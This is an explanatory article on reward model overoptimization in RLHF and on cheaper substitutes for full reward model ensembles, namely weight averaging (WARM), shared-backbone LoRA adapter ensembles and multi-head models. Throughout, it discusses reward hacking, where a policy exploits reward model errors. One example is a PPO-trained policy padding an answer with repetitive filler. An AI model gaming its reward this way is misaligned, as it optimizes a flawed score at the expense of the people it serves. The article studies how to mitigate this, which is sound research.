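# Cheaper Substitutes for Reward Model Ensembles: Weight Averaging, Low-Rank Adapters and Shared Backbones

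## Reward models, overoptimization and full ensembles

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much a person would like the response. Developers use reward models to train language models in qualities that nobody can state as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. The estimate contains errors, and a language model trained hard enough to raise its score will exploit them. Scoring each response with several reward models makes the errors harder to exploit but multiplies the computing resources required. Since early 2024, researchers have proposed methods that need fewer resources and that they hope will give the same protection.

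Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against that reward model. In early 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, most of the interest in training after pretraining was in RLHF. RLHF is now one of several stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and is used for preferences that are hard to quantify.

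### How a reward model learns from preferences

The standard method for training a reward model goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the developers started from a language model fine-tuned on example answers. They removed the last layer, which turns features into word probabilities, and trained the network to output a single number. The rest of the network, called the backbone, is the transformer that turns a prompt and response into features. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of a winner and a loser, so nine responses yield 36 pairs.

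To learn from pairs, the recipe borrows a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, in which the gap between two scores fixes the odds that one side wins:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the response the labeler rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the $N$ pairs in the preference dataset $D$. Since $-\log\sigma(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$, this average is

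$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\,\in\, D}\log\Big(1+e^{\,r(x,y_l)\,-\,r(x,y_w)}\Big).$$

If the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, the formula gives that response a 73% chance of being preferred, and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the model scores the preferred response one point lower, the pair adds 1.31.

This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score would not change the loss, so two reward models trained on the same data can have different zero points, and their scores have to be recentred before they are compared. The loss also treats every label as correct, although the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A reward model therefore learns from many pairs that another labeler would have marked the other way.

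### Two ways to optimize against it

The simpler way to use a finished reward model is best-of-n selection, which works without changing any parameters. The language model, called the policy, produces n responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes many small updates, each raising the probability of responses that scored well.

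Researchers measure how hard they have optimized by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model. For best-of-n it has a closed form,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which comes to about 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. In reinforcement learning the developers estimate it from samples, and they commonly charge the policy for it as well, by training on

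$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

instead of on $r(x,y)$ alone. If the policy $\pi$ has made a response far more likely than it was under the starting model $\pi_{\text{init}}$, the logarithm is large and the penalty cuts into the score. A larger coefficient $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it began.

### Overoptimization and the gold-reward test

Overoptimization, also called reward hacking, is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring it with human judgments would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. They treated the score of the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always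 marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold reward climbed, peaked and came down again. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the gold reward followed

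$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are constants fitted separately for each method ($\beta'$ has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient above). In the best-of-n formula the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta'$, and at twice that distance the policy is back to the quality it started with. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, where it held, so it is more than a curve drawn through known points. Larger proxies and more data both raised the gold reward. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance, whatever their size. A KL penalty helped less than its popularity would suggest: in these runs it acted like stopping early and bought no extra gold reward at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues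 warn that this may depend on their settings.

Why should true quality fall, and not just level off? Suppose first that the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, with $X$ normally distributed too. Picking high proxy scores then picks lucky noise along with real quality, and each extra point of proxy score brings only

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

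points of true quality. That is disappointing, but it is never negative. Gao and colleagues put the actual decline down mainly to distribution shift, the difference between the responses a reward model trained on and those it must score. In the training pairs longer answers may really be better, and the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, out where the rule has stopped being true.

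The distinction matters when several reward models are combined. If k models make independent errors, averaging their scores divides the noise variance by k. Averaging helps against distribution shift only to the extent that the models err in different directions on unfamiliar responses, which is not guaranteed. Gao and colleagues name the correlation between reward models as a reason the synthetic test might not carry over to real labelers. The test also leaves out any gap between what labelers mark as better and what they want.

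The basic pattern has held up since. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

### Full ensembles and three ways to combine scores

A full ensemble is a set of complete reward models, each fine-tuned and stored separately, together with a rule for combining their scores. Each reward model in the set is a member. With members $r_1, \dots, r_k$, mean scoring uses

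$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y),$$

minimum scoring uses

$$R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i(x,y),$$

and lower-confidence-bound scoring, in the form that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, give it, takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the members' standard deviation:

$$R_{\text{LCB}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \cdot \operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k).$$

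This example uses three ensemble members, with their scores recentred to a common zero, to compare two responses to the same prompt. Response A is long, fluent and repetitive, while response B is short and correct. The scores below are invented, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Minimum | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | **2.0** | 0.2 | 1.36 |
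| Response B | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | **1.4** | **1.46** |

Mean scoring picks A because two of the three members overrate length, which raises A's average. Minimum scoring picks B because it uses only the lowest score each answer receives. The lower confidence bound also picks B here, but narrowly, and would switch to A with $\lambda$ below about 0.42. Minimum scoring has no such setting to choose, but it can be too cautious. If members 1 and 2 had been right about A and member 3 had been faulty, it would have rejected the better answer.

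### The result the substitutes claim to match

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the gold-reward test on full ensembles, using open models instead of OpenAI's. Their gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the ensemble members had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. An ensemble normally had five members, all started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

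The policy's starting model wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one. Gao and colleagues had kept such labels clean. Coste and colleagues also made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped, reasoning that human annotators disagree about that often or more. They compared the three scoring rules against the average result of optimizing each member alone. Their confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the variance, whereas the formula above uses the standard deviation. The variance is smaller than the standard deviation when the standard deviation is below one, so their rule penalizes small disagreements less and large ones more.

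The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, which took about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score for 1,000 prompts. With 44-million-parameter members and clean labels, all three scoring rules ended with gold reward up to about 30% higher than that of the single reward models. With 25% of labels flipped, the advantage grew to about 75% (the abstract says "up to 70%"). Under label noise, mean scoring still overoptimized, with gold reward peaking and then declining, but minimum scoring and the variance penalty showed no decline.

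That contrast is the paper's best-known finding, but the final win rates show that it is fairly small. Coste and colleagues also counted how often each ensemble's answer beat a single reward model's answer on gold reward, which is easier to interpret than a percentage gain because a reward score has no natural zero. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter members, the win rates under best-of-n were 57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. At 1.3 billion parameters, the mean reached 72.3% and the variance penalty 73.8%. Most of the benefit in best-of-n came from having five members, and the choice of rule for combining their scores added little by the end of the run.

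The rules differed more clearly under PPO. At 7 million parameters, under noise, the mean won 50.8% of comparisons, roughly chance, against 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty. At 1.3 billion, the mean won 56.2% and the variance penalty 63.1%. But overoptimization was also harder to prevent under PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without visibly lowering gold reward. With the same penalty, the ensembles stayed stable when the researchers extended a noisy run from 3,000 steps to 10,000. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably.

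To explain this, Coste and colleagues measured how much the ensemble members disagreed. During PPO on noisy labels, the variance among members rose by a factor of about 2.5 under mean scoring and by about 20% under the variance penalty. The penalty limits variance by design, but the rise under mean scoring is consistent with the idea that a policy trained without the penalty drifts toward responses that some members badly overrate. The answers also look like ones a reward model would overrate. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO on one reward model named it correctly, then spent a paragraph repeating that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines.

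The usual diagnostics apparently can't identify the one good member for a developer to use in place of the ensemble. In the noise-free runs, the member with the highest validation loss avoided overoptimization, while others with lower losses did not. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth member helped little.

With clean labels, the researchers found it hard to produce overoptimization by best-of-n within the compute they had, so most of the evidence that ensembles prevent it comes from the experiments with noisy labels. Several of the PPO comparisons used only one seed. Five members that share their pretraining can also make the same errors because of it, which is why some researchers want members pretrained separately.

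The models were also small. These experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model guiding a 1.4-billion-parameter policy is far below what developers train today. The test itself has grown somewhat. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in gold reward grew only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with clean labels and with noisy ones. They also proved, for a simplified world in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve, that no policy can gain more than

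$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $s$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ the KL divergence the policy may spend, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The bound applies however one turns the comparisons into a score. In that simplified world, then, five members trained on the same labels face the same ceiling as one, and an ensemble can only help the policy get closer to it.

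### Why people looked for substitutes

Coste and colleagues thought their method needed little compute, since fine-tuning five copies of an existing model takes much less than pretraining a bigger one. That is reasonable at 44 million parameters. But memory and scoring time grow in proportion to the number of ensemble members, and PPO needs all of them loaded while the policy trains. A few months later, Zhang and colleagues could not run PPO with a full ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) calls the approach infeasible for sufficiently large models.

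Three substitutes for full ensembles appeared in the first half of 2024. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) proposed weight averaging, which combines several fine-tuned reward models into a single model by taking the mean of their parameters. In an adapter ensemble, the design that worked best for Zhang and colleagues in PPO, the members share a frozen backbone, but each has its own scoring layer and a small trained low-rank update, known as a LoRA adapter. A multi-head reward model, which Ahmed and colleagues tested against a full ensemble of three, puts several scoring layers on one backbone, and each produces its own reward.

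## The case for averaging weights into one model

Weight averaging merges the ensemble members into a single reward model before scoring starts, so training the policy takes the same compute as with one ordinary reward model. Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind call their version WARM, for weight averaged reward models. They took the idea from image classification, where it had worked well, and were the first to apply it to reward models.

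Averaging weights may not work, because a neural network's parameters work only in combination, and the mean of two good combinations could easily be a bad one. The case for WARM therefore depends on evidence that averaging fine-tuned reward models produces a working model, and that this model scores responses much as the ensemble would.

### The procedure

WARM starts like the InstructGPT recipe, in which developers fine-tune one pretrained language model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and add a scoring layer. That layer normally starts with random values, which cause large, arbitrary changes to the backbone early in training and distort its features. WARM reduces this distortion with linear probing. Developers freeze the backbone, train only the scoring layer on the preference data, and then give every member that trained layer as its starting point. Because the layer already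 fits the data, further training disturbs the backbone's features less, and the members stay closer together.

The developers then fine-tune M reward models on the same preference dataset, with the usual loss. To make the models differ, Ramé and colleagues put the data in a different order for each run and sampled the training settings from a short list. The learning rate was 0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001. The dropout probability, the share of the network's units that training switches off at random, was 5% or 10%. They kept the range narrow because more extreme settings might make the models' weights too different to average.

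They also started the members from different checkpoints of a supervised fine-tuning run, at 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps, and called this method Baklava. The name comes from the diamond shape of the diagram, in which the paths fan out from the pretrained model and meet again in the average. The extra variety requires no extra training, since the run produces the checkpoints anyway, but starting from a very early checkpoint would have cut accuracy drastically.

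The last step is a plain mean, taken separately for each parameter:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ stands for all the parameters of member $i$. The fine-tuning runs are independent, so they can run in parallel on separate machines. Developers still have to run all M of them, and averaging saves memory and scoring time only afterwards. Ramé and colleagues tried to reduce training too, by averaging checkpoints from a single reward model run, but this gave lower accuracy. Early checkpoints were too inaccurate, and late ones were too similar to add anything.

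### Linear mode connectivity

The property that makes averaging possible is called linear mode connectivity. Ramé and colleagues define it through pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which a reward model scores the preferred response at least as high as the other one. Two sets of weights $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are linearly connected on a test set $D$ if, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

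$$\mathrm{Acc}\big(r_{(1-\lambda)\phi_1+\lambda\phi_2},\,D\big)\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Acc}\big(r_{\phi_1},D\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}\big(r_{\phi_2},D\big).$$

The left side is the accuracy of a model partway along the straight line between the two models. The right side is the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted the same way. If one member gets 75% of pairs right and the other 77%, the model halfway between them must get at least 76%. Other papers state the property in terms of loss and call a rise in loss along the line a barrier. Models with no barrier between them lie in the same basin.

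Averaging the weights of neural networks isn't guaranteed to work in general. If we swap two hidden units along with all their connections, the network computes the same function, but its parameters are in a different order. Two networks trained from scratch usually end up with different arrangements. Averaging them might then combine a unit that responds to length in one network with a unit that responds to politeness in the other, producing a unit that does neither job. Fine-tuning starts after the arrangement has settled and changes the parameters only a little.

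The main evidence for this comes from image models. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with networks trained from scratch. They found no barrier between the fine-tuned networks but clear barriers between those trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights. On one set of photographs, two fine-tuned networks ended 193 units apart in parameter space, compared with 815 for two trained from scratch.

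A shared random start does not help because small changes early in training can make networks diverge. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network early in training, changed as little as one weight in the copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. The two still diverged and ended with a loss barrier between them. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable.

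Some evidence from language models also came before WARM. *Rewarded soups* (2023), from Ramé's group, extended linear connectivity to policies that reinforcement learning had tuned on different rewards, and said that this relied on a good pretrained starting point. In WARM, Ramé and colleagues checked the inequality directly for reward models, and it held for pairs that differed in data order, learning rate and supervised checkpoint. The published version of WARM, from 2024, adds a test on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, where the inequality also held. Averaging a model trained only on helpfulness with one trained only on harmlessness even produced a model that captured both.

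### When fine-tuned models do not connect

Shared pretraining does not always keep models in one basin. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 classifiers fine-tuned from the same BERT checkpoint to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The classifiers differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. Some pairs still had large barriers between them, mostly because the models fell into two clusters separated by barriers.

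The models in the two clusters solved the task in different ways. The 12 models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. Their average accuracy on ordinary test data was 83.9%, close to the larger cluster's 84.4%. On sentence pairs that use the same words but mean different things, they averaged 9.6%, compared with 30.1% for the larger cluster. The pattern was weaker on a grammar task, where only one of 48 models was separate from the rest.

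This is a problem for WARM. Reward models are text classifiers of a kind, and one that judges a summary by its vocabulary could be in a different basin from one that judges it by its claims. Their average could then be worse than either model. A full ensemble does not have this problem because it never mixes the models' parameters.

An appendix of the same paper contains a good reply, though. When Juneja and colleagues trained the last layer alone before training the whole network, the barriers shrank greatly and the clusters mostly disappeared. WARM includes this same step. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that was pretrained for longer, also showed no clear clusters, although the barriers between its models were about as high as before.

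More pretraining therefore does not reliably improve stability. Kwok and colleagues found that stability varied greatly between tasks, and that more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning. Ramé and colleagues cite the BERT result as a limitation of linear connectivity. A developer who wants to use WARM on a new model or dataset should check the inequality again, which only requires scoring a test set with the averaged model.

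The check should include the average of all the members, not only averages of pairs. Juneja and colleagues point out that every pair of models in a group can be connected while the region in the middle of the group still has high loss. WARM passes this test on its own data. Ramé and colleagues averaged up to ten members, adding them in several different orders, and accuracy stayed between about 75% and 77%.

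The harder objection is that linearly connected models may be less diverse. Juneja and colleagues note that training the last layer first leaves the models more alike, so combining them can bring only limited benefits. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) found that linearly connected image classifiers behaved identically on test images with altered cues, which suggests that they relied on the same features. Barriers appeared when the learning rate was large, or when a superficial cue predicted the label perfectly. Neyshabur and colleagues had already found that networks fine-tuned from the same weights make similar mistakes. If this carries over to reward models, the models that a developer can safely average are also the ones that benefit least from being combined. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this "delicate trade-off" and use their narrow range of settings to try to balance connectivity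 and diversity.

### Why the average scores almost like the ensemble

Linear connectivity implies only that the averaged model is no worse than its members are on average. The stronger claim, that it can replace an ensemble, depends on a Taylor expansion.

Take one prompt and one response, and write $r(\phi)$ for the score that a reward model with parameters $\phi$ gives them. Let $\bar\phi$ be the mean of the M members' parameters and $\delta_i = \phi_i - \bar\phi$ the distance of member $i$ from that mean, parameter by parameter. Near the mean, each member's score is

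$$r(\phi_i) = r(\bar\phi) + \nabla r(\bar\phi)^{\top}\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top} H\,\delta_i + \dots$$

where $\nabla r$ is the slope of the score in each parameter and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. Now average over the members. The $\delta_i$ add up to zero, because deviations from a mean always do, so the slope term drops out:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r(\phi_i)}_{\text{ensemble's mean score}} - \underbrace{r(\bar\phi)}_{\text{averaged model's score}} = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\delta_i^{\top} H\,\delta_i + \dots$$

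The gap between the two methods scales with the square of the distance between the members, so halving the distance cuts the gap to about a quarter.

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and outputs $f(w) = w^2$, and an ensemble has two such models with weights 1.0 and 1.2. Their mean weight is 1.1, so the weight-averaged model outputs $1.1^2 = 1.21$. The ensemble averages the outputs 1.00 and 1.44 and gets 1.22, which differs by only 0.01.

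Now suppose the weights are −1 and 1. Each member outputs 1, so the ensemble also outputs 1. The mean weight is 0, so the averaged model outputs 0. The members are ten times as far from their mean as before, and the gap between the ensemble's output and the averaged model's is a hundred times as large. This is also a simple example of what goes wrong when averaging networks trained from scratch, since the two members compute the same value with different parameters and their average computes a different value.

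The expansion justifies averaging only when the members are close together relative to the curvature, and nobody can tell in advance whether this holds in a real network. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues proved the squared-distance result for image classifiers in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), but in practice they required only the weaker condition of linear connectivity. The averaged model still behaved much like the ensemble.

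The same paper works out what averaging can and cannot repair. For squared error, the expected error of the averaged model is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\Big] + O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible training runs. The variance is how much a single run deviates from that average, and the covariance is how much two runs deviate from it in the same direction. The last term is the error added by averaging weights instead of scores, and it grows with the squared distance $\bar\Delta^2$ between the members and their mean.

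The benefit of averaging more models shrinks quickly. If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.6 (invented numbers), and the bias and the distance term are ignored, one model has an error of 1. Averaging two models lowers the error to 0.80, six to 0.67 and ten to 0.64, but it cannot fall below 0.6 however many are averaged. Making the models more diverse lowers that limit but increases the distance term.

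Averaging does not reduce bias, and this matters for overoptimization because distribution shift comes in two forms. In the first, the policy writes kinds of responses that the reward model has rarely seen, so reward models from different training runs score them differently. The error is then mainly variance, which averaging reduces. In the second, a rule that held in the training data stops holding. Every run has learned the same rule, so the error is bias and averaging does not remove it. In 2022 Ramé and colleagues showed that weight averaging failed on images of digits whose colour predicted the label in training, when this correlation was reversed in testing. A reward model that has learned to favour long answers is closer to the second case than to the first.

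### Accuracy on unfamiliar summaries

The WARM experiments used a standard summarization dataset of 123,000 Reddit posts, with candidate summaries from versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Ramé and colleagues got the preference labels from PaLM-L, a large Google language model, rather than from human labelers. They prompted it to reason step by step about which summary was better, and presented each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The reward models were PaLM-XXS, a much smaller model from the same family, and each trained for 10,000 steps.

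For testing, the researchers built a set of 92,000 pairs unlike the reward models' training data. The summaries came from several PaLM-XS policies, a size between the other two. Some policies had only been pretrained, some had also been fine-tuned with supervision, and some had been trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled the summaries at high temperature, which makes outputs more varied.

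On these pairs, the averaged model closely matched the two-member ensemble and was, if anything, slightly better. Both beat the individual members, and the gain was larger when the members had different learning rates or supervised checkpoints. But the differences are small, with all the results for pairs, from the weakest single model to the best combination, between about 75.8% and 76.5%. This is good evidence that averaging does no harm and matches the ensemble, but it is not much of a reason on its own to adopt WARM.

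Ramé and colleagues also used the test set to choose which models to average. They trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on the 92,000 pairs, and always averaged from the top, so "WARM with six members" means the best six of ten. They found that this worked better than adding members at random. But the ranking required labelled examples of what optimized policies write, which a developer may not have before training a policy. The single reward models in the comparisons are the two best on the same ranking, so WARM did not get an unfair advantage over them.

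### Best-of-n selection

A reward model's usefulness depends on what a policy does with it, so the next experiments used the reward models to choose summaries. Two models judged the chosen summaries. One was a PaLM-XS reward model that provided the gold reward score and was larger than the members and pretrained separately. It agreed with PaLM-L on 80.1% of the unfamiliar pairs, so it was better than the members but far from perfect. The other was PaLM-L, which compared summaries in pairs.

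One policy wrote 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts. Another, based on Google's older T5 model, wrote 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts. With clean labels, two-member WARM achieved a higher gold reward than the two-member ensemble or either of the best single models, and six-member WARM did better still. With PaLM-L as the judge, summaries selected by WARM beat a random summary from the same policy up to 92.5% of the time. No other method won more than half of its comparisons with six-member WARM.

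These runs are better evidence about ranking than about overoptimization, because quality was still rising at 1,000 summaries per post. With the T5 policy, the reward model that ranked second on the test pairs chose better summaries than the one that ranked first. Combining several models therefore has a practical advantage, because the developer does not have to guess which one to trust. Coste and colleagues had also faced this problem of choosing a reward model.

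Ramé and colleagues also repeated the gold-reward test of Gao and colleagues, and WARM did better there too. They preferred labels from PaLM-L for the main experiments because labels from the gold model changed how much the members differed, which could distort a comparison of ways to combine them.

### Reinforcement learning and the 79.4% win rate

The strongest results for WARM come from reinforcement learning, where overoptimization did occur. The researchers trained a PaLM-XS policy with a version of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, and penalized KL divergence with a coefficient of 0.003.

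The gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point, but with WARM it rose higher and collapsed later than with a single reward model. After 3,500 steps, the policy trained on six averaged reward models beat the starting model in 99.8% of PaLM-L's comparisons, the best result of any policy in the study. The best KL coefficient was also lower for WARM than for a single reward model, because the policy could move further before its quality fell. Coste and colleagues had found the same advantage for full ensembles.

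The win rate that people quote from the paper, 79.4%, is for the six-member WARM policy after 3,500 steps against a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best of the ten individual reward models. That is a large margin over what most developers would otherwise do, which is to train several reward models and keep the best. But the comparison doesn't include an ensemble, so it doesn't show whether averaging weights is better or worse than averaging scores.

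The only ensemble in these experiments had two members and used the mean of their scores, while WARM averaged the weights of up to ten. Ramé and colleagues say they used only two because of the computation required. The comparison is partly fair, because even a two-member ensemble takes twice as much computation at scoring time as WARM with any number of members, and a developer with limited computation for scoring might well face this choice. But comparing WARM with six members to an ensemble of two doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the number of members, which had mattered for Coste and colleagues.

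The fair comparison between WARM and the ensemble is at two members, where both combine the same two reward models. The policy trained on the ensemble collapsed early and reached a clearly lower gold reward than the one trained on WARM's averaged weights. This advantage is larger than expected, since the Taylor expansion predicts that the averaged model and the ensemble should score nearly alike, as they did on the 92,000 test pairs.

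One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning searches for responses with unusually high scores, where a small difference between two reward models on ordinary summaries could become a large one. Ramé and colleagues believe this difference favours averaging because averaging reduces the influence of features that only some of the runs learned, though they develop this argument mainly for wrong labels. The result may also be partly due to chance. It comes from a single pair of members, which is too few to settle the question, and the paper shows only one curve for each method and reports no win rate for the two-member average directly against the two-member ensemble.

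Going from six members to ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because they ranked the members by accuracy, so the last four were less accurate than the first six. Another possible reason, based on the error formula, is that adding members reduces the error very little once their shared errors dominate. Delaying the collapse is still useful because a developer who cannot measure true quality is less likely to ruin the policy by stopping training too late.

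### What averaging gives up

Ramé and colleagues name two things that an ensemble can do and WARM cannot. The first is to show when its members disagree. An averaged model returns one score, which can be the same for a response that all the members would score similarly and one on which their scores would vary widely. This rules out minimum and lower-confidence-bound scoring, so WARM can only replace an ensemble that uses the mean. Ramé and colleagues reply that plain averaging often does about as well as rules that account for uncertainty. That fits the best-of-n results of Coste and colleagues, but not their PPO runs with noisy labels. A developer could keep the separate members to measure disagreement, but would then have to run the full ensemble again.

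The WARM paper also acknowledges the problem of shared biases, noting that if every member relies mostly on the length of a summary, the averaged model will probably do so too. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) later supported this concern, finding that WARM failed to stop policies from amplifying a bias that the reward models had learned.

WARM also cannot combine different kinds of models. An ensemble can include reward models with different architectures, or with the same architecture and separate pretraining, because it only uses their scores. Weight averaging requires parameters that correspond one to one and lie in the same loss basin, so every member has to be fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and inherits its errors.

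## The case for several low-rank adapters on one model

An adapter ensemble keeps the separate scores that weight averaging discards, and saves memory by sharing one frozen backbone. However, small adapters may not make the members different enough to prevent them from all overrating the same responses.

### How an adapter becomes a member

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. Each layer of a transformer multiplies its input by large matrices of weights, and ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry in them. LoRA freezes the matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds on:

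$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}}\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times d_{\text{in}}}$$

$A$ compresses the layer's input to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the adapter's rank, and $B$ turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training normally starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the original.

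To build an ensemble of k members, developers train k adapters, each with its own scoring layer. Member $i$ gives the score

$$r_i(x,y) = v_i^{\top}\,h(x,y;\,W + B_iA_i),$$

where $h$ is the vector of features that the backbone produces with adapter $i$ in place and $v_i$ is the member's scoring layer. Each response has to pass through the backbone once for every member, so sharing the backbone saves memory but not computation. The result is k separate scores, and mean, minimum and lower-confidence-bound scoring all work on them as they do in a full ensemble.

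### Merging the adapters gives a different model

Developers can also merge several adapters into one, which is easy to confuse with an adapter ensemble. Suppose a layer receives the input $z$, and we average the outputs it would give with each adapter. Matrix multiplication is linear, so

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(W+B_iA_i)\,z \;=\; \Big(W+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}B_iA_i\Big)z.$$

The right side is a single layer with a single update. Doing this in every layer produces one model with one set of features, which is the same as weight averaging.

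Averaging the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately is riskier than averaging the products $BA$. For example, suppose two members have matrices that are single numbers, with $(B,A)$ equal to $(1,1)$ in one and $(-1,-1)$ in the other. Both products are 1, so their mean is 1. But the $B$ values and the $A$ values each average to 0, so the product of the averages is 0 and the merged adapter leaves the base model unchanged.

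### Three adapters against three full reward models

Zhang and colleagues compared adapters directly with a full ensemble. Their policy was a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that could follow instructions but had no preference training, and their reward models started from the same weights. Every ensemble had three members and used mean scoring. GPT-4 judged the policy's answers to the AlpacaEval instructions by comparing each with an answer from a GPT-3 baseline.

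Adapters alone did not work well. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the backbone never having learned to predict rewards, so they first fine-tuned the whole backbone on one preference dataset, with three scoring layers attached. Then they froze it and trained the adapters and scoring layers on a second dataset of human preferences. This takes one full fine-tuning run instead of three, but the members now share that fine-tuning as well as their pretraining. Any mistake the backbone learns from the first dataset is passed to all three members, and only the small adapters can correct it.

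In best-of-n selection, with n at 50, 100 and 200, the adapter ensemble and the full ensemble shared the best win rates over ten repetitions. This is the most direct evidence that adapters can replace full reward models, but it comes from mild optimization. Choosing the best of 200 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of about 4.3, compared with 8.4 in the longest runs of Coste and colleagues. Win rates at three values of n also do not test whether quality eventually falls.

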